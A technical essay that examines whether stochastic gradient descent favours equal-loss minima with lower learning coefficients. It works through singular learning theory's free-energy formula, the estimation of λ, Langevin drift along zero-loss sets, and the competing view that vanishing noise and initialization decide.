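# Does stochastic gradient descent prefer minima with a lower learning coefficient when the loss is equal?

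## Equal-loss minima and what the free-energy formula predicts

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training is the search for parameters at which the network fits a set of examples, and a loss function scores the misfit. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch alone, and moves the parameters w a short way downhill:

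w_new = w − η ∇L_batch(w)

Here η is the learning rate. The SGD noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the gradient over all the examples, and its size and direction vary with the current parameters.

Large networks have many parameter settings with equally low loss, and a training run ends at only one of them. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed within Bayesian statistics, ranks these settings by their learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner with enough data assigns most of its probability to the settings where this coefficient is lowest. SGD is not a Bayesian learner, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but calls it an open question whether it also holds for gradient descent. The answer matters in practice because two networks with the same training loss can behave differently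 on inputs unlike their training data.

### Why so many minima tie

Some of the surplus is trivial. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one can double the weights going into the unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's function. Other freedoms exist only at particular weight settings. In Levine's example, a column of zeros in one layer's weight matrix cancels whatever the matching row of the preceding layer computes, so that row can take any values without changing the network's function. Different solutions therefore leave different amounts of freedom, which the learning coefficient measures.

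A network's capacity also allows more solutions to tie on training loss. Levine cites Zhang and colleagues' result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Large networks reach zero training error even on random labels. So a network can reach zero training loss by storing the answers one at a time (a memorising solution) or by computing a rule that also works on unseen data (a generalising solution). Both lie in the zero-loss set, which consists of all parameter settings with exactly zero training loss. This set usually contains curves and surfaces, which may cross one another.

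A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over parameters instead of choosing a single point. It starts from a prior density φ(w), and after n examples its posterior density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss per example. The loss is a negative log-likelihood, such as cross-entropy or squared error with a fixed noise level. Two points with equal loss and equal prior density have equal posterior density, but the region around one may have more posterior weight because it contains many more parameters that fit almost as well.

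### The volume law

Take a minimum w*, draw a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to this local setting. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient of the minimum, m is its multiplicity (a positive integer), and c is a constant.

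With one parameter and loss w², the parameters within tolerance ε fill the interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The quartic valley is flatter at the bottom, and the ratio of its interval's length to the quadratic one's grows as ε shrinks. The table gives the share of the parameter range that falls within tolerance when every parameter runs from −1 to 1.

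| Loss | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row is Levine's example of a singular loss. This loss is zero along both coordinate axes, and their crossing at the origin multiplies the volume by a logarithmic factor, whose power is set by m. If two minima have the same λ, the one with the higher m is more degenerate.

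When the loss is a sum of k squares, λ = k/2, however many other parameters are free. So in the simplest cases, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. A model with d parameters and no free directions has λ = d/2, and networks with free directions have a lower λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as roughly the number of extra bits of precision the parameters need to halve an already small error.

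Scaling the loss by a positive factor changes the constant c but not λ. For example, the loss 100w² gives an interval ten times shorter than w² at every tolerance, yet λ is 1/2 for both. Smoothly stretching or bending the coordinates also changes only c, so the ReLU rescaling above does not affect λ. A low λ also does not guarantee that a function is simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16, while the identity has λ = 1/2. They consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks are less prone to this problem, but they do not prove it.

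### From volume to posterior odds

A region's unnormalised posterior weight is the integral of φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) over that region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

The volume law yields F in a few lines. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove the step for a fixed loss function. Suppose the loss is zero at the minimum and the prior is flat. Slicing the region by loss level turns the integral of exp(−nL(w)) into the integral of e^(−u) V(u/n) over u from zero to infinity. The factor e^(−u) suppresses large u, so only parameters with loss of order 1/n contribute much. Inserting the volume law at that tolerance gives a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Take minus the logarithm, put back the loss L at the minimum, and the result is

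F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

For real data, the sample loss fluctuates around its average, and the theorem needs conditions to control these fluctuations. Lau and colleagues list four: the model must depend analytically on its parameters, the prior must be positive at w*, no other minimum in the ball may be more degenerate than w*, and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must stay within a bound set by its mean. The variance condition holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether this condition is a reasonable assumption for experiments on real data.

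The posterior odds of minimum A against minimum B are exp(F_B − F_A), or

odds = constant × exp(n(L_B − L_A)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A) × (log n)^(m_A − m_B)

Suppose n = 10,000, minima A and B have equal losses and multiplicities, and A's learning coefficient is lower by 0.5, the difference made by one extra squared term in the loss at B. Ignoring the constant, the odds are 10,000^0.5, or 100 to 1, in favour of A. One extra unit of multiplicity at either minimum would multiply the odds in its favour by log 10,000, about 9.2.

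If A fits slightly worse, the higher loss cancels the advantage of its lower learning coefficient when n(L_A − L_B) equals 0.5 × log n. At n = 10,000 this is 4.6, or a loss difference of about 0.00046 per example. Training losses of 0.001 and 0.002 would look equal on a typical plot, but they differ by more than twice that amount. "Equal loss" is therefore a strict condition, and it gets stricter with more data. At a million examples, the gap of 0.5 gives odds of 1,000 to 1, but a loss difference of 0.000007 cancels them. When the gap in learning coefficients is larger, it takes a larger loss difference to cancel it. With a gap of 50 at n = 10,000, that difference is 0.046.

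The neglected constant can also affect which minimum the posterior favours. Compare a steep quartic valley, with loss 1,000,000 w⁴, to a quadratic one with loss w². The quartic has the lower λ, so the posterior must eventually favour it as the number of examples grows. Working out both integrals shows that this happens only above about a million examples, and that the posterior favours the quadratic below that. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that nobody knows the lower-order terms in general, and that they could in principle keep the predicted effects from appearing even in toy systems.

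### Examples and steps, population and sample

In all of these formulas, n counts training examples, not training steps, so running SGD ten times longer on the same 10,000 examples changes neither n nor the posterior. Bayesian learning means revising the posterior as more data comes in, and Murfet told Filan that applying its predictions to the course of an SGD run has no rigorous justification yet. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen data. It uses λ to rank the competing solutions and treats when SGD moves between them as a separate question about dynamics.

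The theory and SGD also use different losses. The theory defines λ using the population loss L, the average over all data the source could produce, while SGD descends the sample loss L_n on one fixed training set. The two losses may nearly agree for a generalising solution. A memorising solution has zero sample loss but a high population loss, so it need not be a minimum of L, in which case the theorem as stated does not apply to it. With fresh examples, the nL term would distinguish it from a generalising solution long before a difference in λ mattered.

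One can instead apply the volume law directly to the training loss, since Wang and Zhu's derivation needs only an analytic function and a small number in place of 1/n. If the loss is squared error over N separate target values, and small parameter changes at a solution can shift all N outputs independently, then the training loss near that solution is a sum of N squares in suitable coordinates. This gives λ = N/2, whatever rule the network has learned. A memorising and a generalising solution can therefore differ in λ only if the outputs cannot all move independently at one or both of them. So any claim that one fitted solution has a lower coefficient than another depends on which of the two losses was used to calculate λ.

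### Estimating λ for a trained network

Exact values of λ are available for only a few kinds of model. For the rest, researchers use an estimate λ̂, which Lau and colleagues define as

λ̂ = nβ (average loss near w* − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

The average runs over parameters drawn from a softened posterior around w*, with density proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). The γ term keeps the draws close to w*. The one-parameter examples show why the method works. Without the γ term, the average of w² under the density exp(−nβ w²) is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

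Lau and colleagues get the draws by running stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that resembles SGD with extra noise. The run starts at w*. Each step moves down the gradient of nβ times a batch loss, with a pull of strength γ back toward w* and random noise of equal strength in every direction. They discard the early part of the run (the first 90% in their main tests) and average the loss over the rest.

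At n = 10,000 the multiplier nβ is about 1,086, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to an average rise in loss of only 0.00046. This equals the break-even difference above because both are 0.5 divided by n/log n. If the trained network's loss is 0.00046 above the local minimum, λ̂ comes out too low by about 0.5.

A leftover slope can even make the estimate negative. For a perfectly straight slope, Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, finds λ̂ = −(nβ)² |g|²/γ, where g is the gradient. With γ = 1 and n = 10,000, a gradient of length 0.001 gives an estimate of about −1.2. This error is easy to see because no true coefficient is negative, but on a gentle slope inside a curved valley the same bias lowers the estimate and still leaves it plausible.

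Lau and colleagues describe other ways the estimate can go wrong. If the steps are too small or the chain is too short, the sampler doesn't spread out enough and λ̂ comes out too low. Steps that are too large make the sampler numerically unstable and push λ̂ up, sometimes to overflow. If the tether is too strong, it outweighs the effect of the loss's shape on the sampler. If it is too weak, the sampler can move to a region of lower loss, which again produces negative values. They therefore fix one set of sampler settings before comparing networks and treat the results as relative values.

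Cai looked at an alternative that multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², and so needs no reference loss. But evaluating the loss on small batches adds variance, which can hide the direction of a trend as well as its size. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, this batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw figure at epoch 40. The raw figure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, but after Cai subtracted the noise, all five showed a trough and then a rise.

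Researchers have mainly tested λ̂ on deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because λ has exact formulas there. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) recovered the theoretical values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also found that SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower full-gradient sampler on a small ReLU network. However, their theoretical value was the lowest coefficient of any minimum, while they measured λ̂ at a randomly chosen minimum.

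Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested estimates of λ at minima constructed so that each one's own λ could be computed. SGLD was accurate at ordinary minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Two adaptive samplers, which rescale the step for each parameter, were less sensitive to step size but too high at the ordinary minima. Both errors exaggerate the difference in λ between more and less degenerate minima, which is the difference at issue in this debate. In a small language model, where there is no exact value to compare against, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no warning sign. The theorems that guarantee convergence for such samplers rest on assumptions that fail for deep linear networks, so confidence in λ̂ comes from tests like these. The tests support using λ̂ to rank minima, with fixed settings and several runs,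 much more than they support its absolute values.

### Three things "SGD selects" can mean

The posterior odds compare the weights of two regions at equilibrium. An SGD run is a finite path, and a "preference" for low λ can refer to three different facts about such paths.

One measure is how often runs end at each solution, counted over many random starting points and batch orders. This frequency need not match the odds that the free-energy formula predicts. For example, a loss with a single parameter can have a quartic minimum at −1, a quadratic minimum at +1, and a peak between them at zero. At n = 10,000, the gap of 1/4 in λ gives the quartic minimum odds of about 10 to 1, up to the constant factor. But gradient descent with small steps, started from positions spread evenly around zero, ends at each minimum half the time. The split depends on the position of the peak and the spread of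 starting points, neither of which affects λ.

Preference can also mean drift along the zero-loss set after a run has reached it. Lau and colleagues illustrate low coefficients with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both coordinate axes. Away from the origin, it rises as a fourth power around the w₁ axis, where λ = 1/4, and as a square around the w₂ axis, where λ = 1/2. The arms of the two axes belong to different strata, which are parts of the zero-loss set where λ and m are constant. The axes meet at the origin, so no barrier separates them. But the gradient is zero on both axes, so plain gradient descent stays wherever it first arrives. Only noise can move the parameters toward the arms with the lower λ, and whether it does depends on how it acts at each point along the path.

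The third meaning is crossing a barrier between disconnected minima. Here Wang and Zhu have an exact result, though for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus random noise of the same strength in every direction and at every point. They consider two separate connected sets of zero-loss parameters, joined by a single ordinary mountain pass of height h. With d parameters and noise temperature T, the mean time to cross out of the first set is, for small T,

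time ≈ constant × T^(λ − d/2) × (log 1/T)^(m−1) × exp(h/T)

where λ and m describe the most degenerate part of the set the process is leaving. A lower λ means a longer stay. At T = 0.0001, a gap of 0.5 makes the stay 100 times as long, again up to a constant. Over many crossings back and forth, these unequal stays add up to the equilibrium odds.

Many crossings can take an impractically long time. At the same temperature, a barrier of only 0.01 multiplies the waiting time in either direction by e^100, or about 10^43. A process that never crosses stays in the first minimum it finds, even if the equilibrium odds strongly favor the other. Wang and Zhu also state that extending their formula to SGD would require control of its noise, which varies with position, unlike Langevin noise.

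## The view that SGD behaves enough like a Bayesian sampler to prefer low coefficients

This view requires only that SGD favor the same equal-loss solutions as the Bayesian posterior, even if its odds differ greatly from the posterior odds. The argument starts from the similarity between SGD and Langevin dynamics, which both move downhill with random errors. Given enough time, Langevin dynamics at temperature T visits parameters with a density proportional to exp(−L/T). When T = 1/n, this density is the posterior for a flat prior.

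According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would amount to Langevin dynamics if its noise were equally strong at every position and in every direction. At the right temperature, the long-run probability of each minimum would then follow from its free energy. Levine adds that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But real SGD noise varies with position and direction, and real runs are short, so this view depends on how much of the preference for low λ remains under those conditions.

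### SGD around a single minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed how SGD behaves near a minimum when the learning rate is constant. The parameters keep moving around the minimum rather than settling at it, and over time their positions form a stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance throughout the neighbourhood, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is quadratic and rises in every direction from the minimum.

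Under these assumptions the stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Suppose that in one direction the loss is (a/2)x² and the gradient on a single example has variance c, independent of the noise in other directions. With learning rate η and batches of b examples, SGD's position in that direction has variance ηc/(2ab). The posterior has variance 1/(na). These variances are equal when η = 2b/(nc), which is 0.0064 for n = 10,000, b = 32 and c = 1.

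If c differs between directions, no single learning rate matches them all. Mandt and colleagues derive the best compromise, which uses the average c in the formula. They also prove that rescaling each step by the inverse of the noise covariance gives exact posterior samples. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the measured spread of SGD closely matched their prediction.

The assumption of a quadratic loss limits what this result can show about learning coefficients. The minima the theorem covers have no flat directions, so they all have λ = d/2 and m = 1, and SGD can't favor one over another for its lower learning coefficient. In a flat direction, a is zero, and any noise there makes the formula's variance infinite. The result therefore describes how SGD spreads around a single minimum and doesn't give the probability of ending up at one minimum rather than another.

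*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) later complicated the local picture too, pointing out that minibatch noise depends on the current weights, so its covariance is not constant. Theorists often approximate the noise variance as proportional to the curvature, c = κa. Substituting this into the formula above gives SGD a variance of ηκ/(2b), which is the same in steep and shallow directions. The posterior spreads further in shallow directions, so SGD with this noise lacks the response to flatness that the Bayesian analogy requires.

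SGD may also have no single stationary distribution to compare with the posterior. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) suggests that at small learning rates there are several separate distributions around different minima, and that which one a run occupies depends on its history. The general form of the stationary distribution was still unknown when *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviewed the solved cases. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) finds that, in the long run, SGD concentrates where an energy function is lowest, and that this function depends on the noise statistics as well as the loss. Since λ depends only on the loss, it cannot by itself determine which of two minima SGD prefers.

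### Which functions do training runs find?

Another approach is to set aside the dynamics and count where training runs end. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) counted functions instead of parameters. In their main test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training images, stopped at the first epoch (pass through the data) with no training errors, and recorded the network's answers on 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if all 100 answers agreed, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They then measured how often SGD reached each function over a million runs, each starting from new random weights.

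The direct Bayesian counterpart to SGD is to draw random weights and keep the networks that fit the training data, a method called Guess & Check. Chiang and colleagues later tried this on very simple tasks and found that the networks they kept generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. The method is infeasible for 10,000 images because, as *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes, a random function fits n binary labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. Mingard and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, which describes the random functions that an infinitely wide network computes before training. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

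The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each sample. Each function's probabilities in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average probability of a function is about 10⁻³⁰. Mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures, datasets and optimizers. They concluded that the main bias toward simple functions exists before training, in how parameters map to functions, and that the choice of optimizer and its settings adds smaller differences.

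This is better evidence about competing solutions than any analysis of a single valley because it counts where training runs end. The functions that training finds most often are, to a good approximation, those that appear most often in the Bayesian sample. But Mingard and colleagues did not measure λ, and agreement on functions does not imply a preference for low λ. The posterior probability of a function adds up the weight of all the parameters that compute it. A function could therefore be common because it has many separate minima with a high λ, or because the constant factor in its volume is large. The runs also stopped as soon as the classifications were right, when the squared-error loss could still be well above zero, so the volume law may not apply, since it describes the limit of small loss.

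At n = 10,000, a gap of 0.25 in λ changes the posterior odds by a factor of ten, so SGD could agree with the Bayesian posterior to within a factor of ten without preferring the lower λ. Also, about 23,000 of the SGD runs (2.3%) ended at functions that never appeared in a million Bayesian draws.

The follow-up *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) again reports approximate agreement in very wide networks. One of its tests trains only the last layer of a network of width 16,384 to zero loss, a setting in which the correspondence with a Gaussian process becomes exact. The output is then linear in the trainable weights, so the zero-loss set is a single flat subspace with the same λ at every point. SGD can therefore match Bayesian function probabilities even when all the minima have the same λ.

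Scherlis and Belrose (2025) give a more careful version of the view in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They think training probably does not sample from the posterior, partly because SGD's density within an unevenly curved basin does not match the posterior. Even a Langevin sampler would need an unrealistically long time to sample from it. They endorse the weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the volume of its low-loss region under the prior. This requires the distribution of initial weights to spread runs across basins in proportion to these volumes, since the optimizer's noise acts only within each basin.

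In Scherlis and Belrose's experiments, networks that generalised badly occupied smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised well. They chose to measure the volume itself, whereas λ is the rate at which the volume shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced, and the two can rank minima differently at any finite tolerance. Evidence that SGD favours large volumes is therefore indirect evidence that it favours low λ.

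### Drift along a connected zero-loss set

The missing link to λ exists for one kind of motion. Suppose training has reached a connected zero-loss set whose strata have different learning coefficients. Isotropic noise then pushes the parameters toward the strata with lower λ, as Larsson showed in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), partly by proof and partly by heuristic argument. The equation is

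dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the training loss, dB is isotropic noise and β is one over the learning rate. The process starts on the zero-loss set. As β grows, the slope holds the process ever closer to that set, but noise can still move it along the set.

The loss V = x₁⁴x₂² is the earlier example of two crossing axes, with the axes swapped. Suppose the process starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The loss around the x₁-axis is a constant times x₂², so λ = 1/2 there. When β is large, x₂ fluctuates much faster than x₁ changes, and one can hold x₁ fixed while working out the fluctuations:

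dx₂ = −2βx₁⁴x₂ dt + √2 dB

This keeps x₂ near zero with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴). The average of βV is βx₁⁴ times that variance, which is 1/2 at every point of the axis away from the origin. (It equals λ for the same reason that the estimator λ̂ works.)

The motion along the axis depends on the slope in x₁, which is 4x₁³x₂², or 4V/x₁. Multiplying by −β and replacing βV with its average of 1/2 gives

dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB

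So the fluctuations across the valley produce a steady pull along it toward the origin. This pull also follows from the valley's shape. The strip of parameters within a given loss tolerance has a width proportional to 1/x₁², so it widens toward the origin, and isotropic noise moves the process into the wider part more often than out of it.

This equation describes a Bessel process. With noise of this strength, a Bessel process of dimension δ has drift (δ − 1)/x. When δ is a positive whole number, the process gives the distance from the origin of a randomly moving point in δ-dimensional space. Here δ − 1 = −2, so δ = −1. A negative dimension can't be interpreted this way, but the drift toward the origin is strong enough that the process reaches it and cannot leave again along the x₁-axis.

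On average x₁² falls by 2 per unit of time, so the mean time to reach the origin from x₁ = 1 is 1/2. One unit of time in Larsson's equation corresponds to 1/η² steps of SGD, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient noise has variance 2 in each coordinate, SGD takes about 5,000 steps to reach the origin at a learning rate of 0.01 and 500,000 at 0.001.

At the origin the process joins the x₂-axis stratum. The valley around this axis is quartic, so λ = 1/4 and the average of βV is 1/4. The slope in x₂ is 2V/x₂, which gives a drift of −1/(2x₂) and a Bessel dimension of 1/2. This drift also points toward the origin, but it is too weak to hold the process there. The process keeps moving along the x₂-axis, on both sides of the origin, and does not return to the x₁-axis.

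| | On the x₁-axis | On the x₂-axis |
|---|---|---|
| λ away from the origin | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Width of the valley at distance x | proportional to 1/x² | proportional to 1/√x |
| Average of βV | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pull toward the origin | 2/x | 1/(2x) |
| Bessel dimension | −1 | 1/2 |
| On reaching the origin | leaves this axis for good | passes through and stays on this axis |

Multiplicity can also decide the outcome. With the loss a²b², every point on the two axes has λ = 1/2, but the multiplicity m is 2 at the origin and 1 elsewhere. The Bessel dimension is zero on each axis, so the process is certain to reach the origin and stop there, although the mean time to do so is infinite.

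Larsson's theorem carries part of this calculation over to every nonnegative real-analytic loss, that is, one that equals a power series near each point. The theorem concerns an integral known as a Dirichlet form,

∫ ∇f · ∇g exp(−βV) dx

which encodes how the diffusion moves, with f and g as test functions. For each stratum, Larsson uses test functions that vary only along it and vanish near any more degenerate one. Multiplied by β^λ (log β)^(1−m), the integral then converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone. This limit defines a continuous random motion within the stratum. Inside the region under study, the motion can leave only by hitting a more degenerate stratum, with a lower λ or with the same λ and a higher m.

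The motion from one stratum to the next suggests that the process moves only toward more degenerate strata and ends at the most degenerate one it can reach by moving continuously through the zero-loss set. Larsson does not prove that Langevin paths converge to this limit process, or that the motions on successive strata join into a single process.

Even as a heuristic, this is the most direct support for the view, because it compares solutions with equal loss and different λ and gives the direction of movement between them. It does not rank solutions in separate pieces of the zero-loss set. Wang and Zhu's crossing-time formula applies to those, and in it the waiting time depends mainly on the barrier, with λ making only an adjustment. The formula gives the mean waiting time, but the chance of a crossing during a training run of fixed length depends on the full distribution.

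The λ in Larsson's theorem is that of the training loss on a fixed sample. As the previous section explained, λ = N/2 at any solution where small parameter changes can shift all N training outputs independently. If this holds at a memorising solution, at a generalising one and all along the path between them, the theorem gives no reason to expect drift from one to the other. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Weight decay adds a pull toward small weights along each stratum, but the theorem still holds with a different weighting.

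The assumption of isotropic noise is the most serious restriction, since SGD noise is not isotropic. If the noise covariance on the x₁-axis instead equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then the noise acts only across the valley, with variance 2x₁⁴. Repeating the calculation gives x₂ a variance of 1/(2β) at every x₁, and the drift along the axis becomes −2x₁³. The parameters still move toward the origin, but the drift weakens as they approach and they never reach it. Larsson calls noise with the Hessian as its covariance a case of particular interest, but says the methods do not immediately extend to it. If the noise vanishes completely on the zero-loss set, trajectories can get stuck there, and the opposing view in the next section is based on this.

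SGD noise can also favor some minima over others with the same λ. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies a two-weight model with noisy labels and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 1. Its minima form a hyperbola, and λ = 1/2 at every point on it. SGD nevertheless drifts along the curve and settles where the expected squared gradient is smallest, at w₁ = w₂ = 1 or w₁ = w₂ = −1, depending on the initialization. Drift along a set of minima is therefore not by itself evidence that SGD prefers lower λ.

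### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

In *Almost Bayesian* (ICLR 2026), Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to build SGD's departures from Bayesian sampling into the theory. They observe that late in training the weights often wander more slowly than a random walk, in which the distance from the start grows as t^(1/2). They measured smaller exponents in many networks, and they compare the weights to particles seeping through a porous material. Low-loss parameters correspond to the pores and high-loss ones to the solid walls.

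Two numbers describe this medium. The learning coefficient λ measures how the volume of the pores scales. The spectral dimension d_s measures how fast a diffusing particle explores them, since the volume it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then says that distance grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)). From this Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a diffusion coefficient at a length scale ξ:

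D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

If a steady state exists, its density in a region where D is constant is proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is the learning rate. With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior (the posterior at a different temperature), and D adjusts the temperature to account for how easily SGD can move through the region.

In this model, constant D means constant λ, so the formula holds inside a region where λ does not vary. Within that region, it gives equal density to parameters with equal loss, but the density is normalised separately for each region. Calculating the odds between two regions with different λ also requires the rates at which SGD moves between them in each direction, which the steady-state formula does not give.

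In a separate result for isotropic noise, the paper finds that the time to leave a low-loss region is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the loss tolerance, and inversely proportional to the size of the exits. For exits of equal size, the process therefore stays longer in a region with lower λ. This agrees with Wang and Zhu, whose result also depends on isotropic noise.

Replacing SGD's noise with a single number D is also harder to justify than it looks. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the noise covariance to be proportional to the Hessian, and they note that almost all the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero late in training. Such noise acts in only a few directions. Their proof makes the difference between this covariance and an isotropic one as small as desired by lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch. But these changes shrink the noise by the same factor in every direction,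 so it stays as uneven as before relative to its size.

Another difficulty is the length scale ξ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker read their formula as giving faster diffusion at lower λ, which is correct when ξ is above 1. But they use ξ = 0.5 in their main comparison with the posterior, and at that value the formula gives slower diffusion at lower λ. With d_s = 10, for example, D is 2 at λ = 15 and 4 at λ = 20.

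Their experiments on movement support the claim that diffusion is slow. In three small language models trained further on a collection of short stories, distance grew as t to the power 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49. In three image models, the power was 0.004 or less. The fitted curves explained at least 98% of the variance. However, they calculate d_s by multiplying the fitted power by 2λ̂, so λ̂ cancels when they use d_s to predict the distance, and any other positive number in its place would fit equally well.

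In fifty networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their initial weights, λ̂ gave little information about the speed. λ̂ ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. With settings this similar, most of the variation in d_s came from the fitted power.

For the comparison with the posterior, they trained 500 networks from different initial weights on 512 points in two interlocking crescents. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and was trained for 200 epochs (800 steps) with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01. They discarded runs that did not converge and estimated λ for the rest. The estimates λ̂ were concentrated toward the low end of their range.

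They then approximated the posterior with SGLD, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared how much weight SGD and the sampler gave each cluster. Uncorrected SGD favoured one cluster. After the correction with ξ = 0.5, its cluster weights almost matched the sampler's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean identical distributions).

This test comes closer than the distance measurements to examining a choice between solutions, but its design favours agreement. Hennick and De Baerdemacker started the sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ̂, so SGD had already determined where the sampler began. They also picked ξ by checking which value made the distributions agree. A histogram of the endpoints cannot show a preference for low λ̂ without some measure of how many higher-λ̂ solutions SGD could have reached. The run of 800 steps is also short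 for finding a steady state.

The estimates of λ may be too low, because each came from a single SGLD chain of 400 draws with no early draws discarded.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that their theory assumes large batches and that label noise could keep SGD from reaching any steady state. In their grokking experiments, small batches led to sudden jumps in both the weights and λ̂, which they acknowledge their present equation does not describe. This is a serious gap because the question is about how SGD chooses between solutions, and a jump from a memorising to a generalising solution is such a choice. Repeated runs on a task with two known solutions, as in the bracket-matching experiment of *Patterning* (2026), test this choice more directly.

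## The view that starting point and vanishing noise decide

Langevin noise keeps the parameters moving everywhere on the zero-loss set. SGD noise comes from gradients, which shrink where the model's output stops responding to its parameters. On this view, SGD can therefore halt at a minimum that a sampler of the Bayesian posterior would leave, and where it halts depends largely on where it started.

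### Why the noise can vanish at a minimum

With squared error, the gradient on one example is the residual (the prediction minus the target) times the gradient of the model's output, so the noise vanishes if either factor is zero on every example. If the network fits every example exactly, all residuals are zero and minibatch SGD stops moving, as HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shape Matters*. Label noise keeps the residuals away from zero, but a parameter direction still receives no noise if moving along it changes none of the outputs.

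Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, study this effect in models with one or two parameters. The model is f = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial. Inputs x and targets y are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the best prediction is always zero and the minima are the points where Q = 0. Apart from a constant, the average loss is Q²/2. (Corlouer and Macé drop the half and write each landscape as Q².) On a batch of B examples, the gradient is

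g = s ∇Q(w), where s is the batch average of x(Q(w)x − y)

Here s is a single random number with mean Q and variance (1 + 2Q²)/B. The covariance of the SGD noise is therefore

Σ = (1 + 2Q²)/B × ∇Q ∇Qᵀ

The 1 in the bracket comes from the random targets, and without it the noise would vanish at every minimum. The noise instead vanishes only at minima where ∇Q is zero, because the gradient there is zero on every batch, whatever the targets.

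At a minimum, ∇Q ∇Qᵀ is also the Hessian of the loss, so the noise covariance equals the Hessian divided by B. Corlouer and Macé extend this proportionality to the neighbourhood of the minimum. Both matrices shrink at the same rate there, but the proportionality is only approximate because the constant varies between entries.

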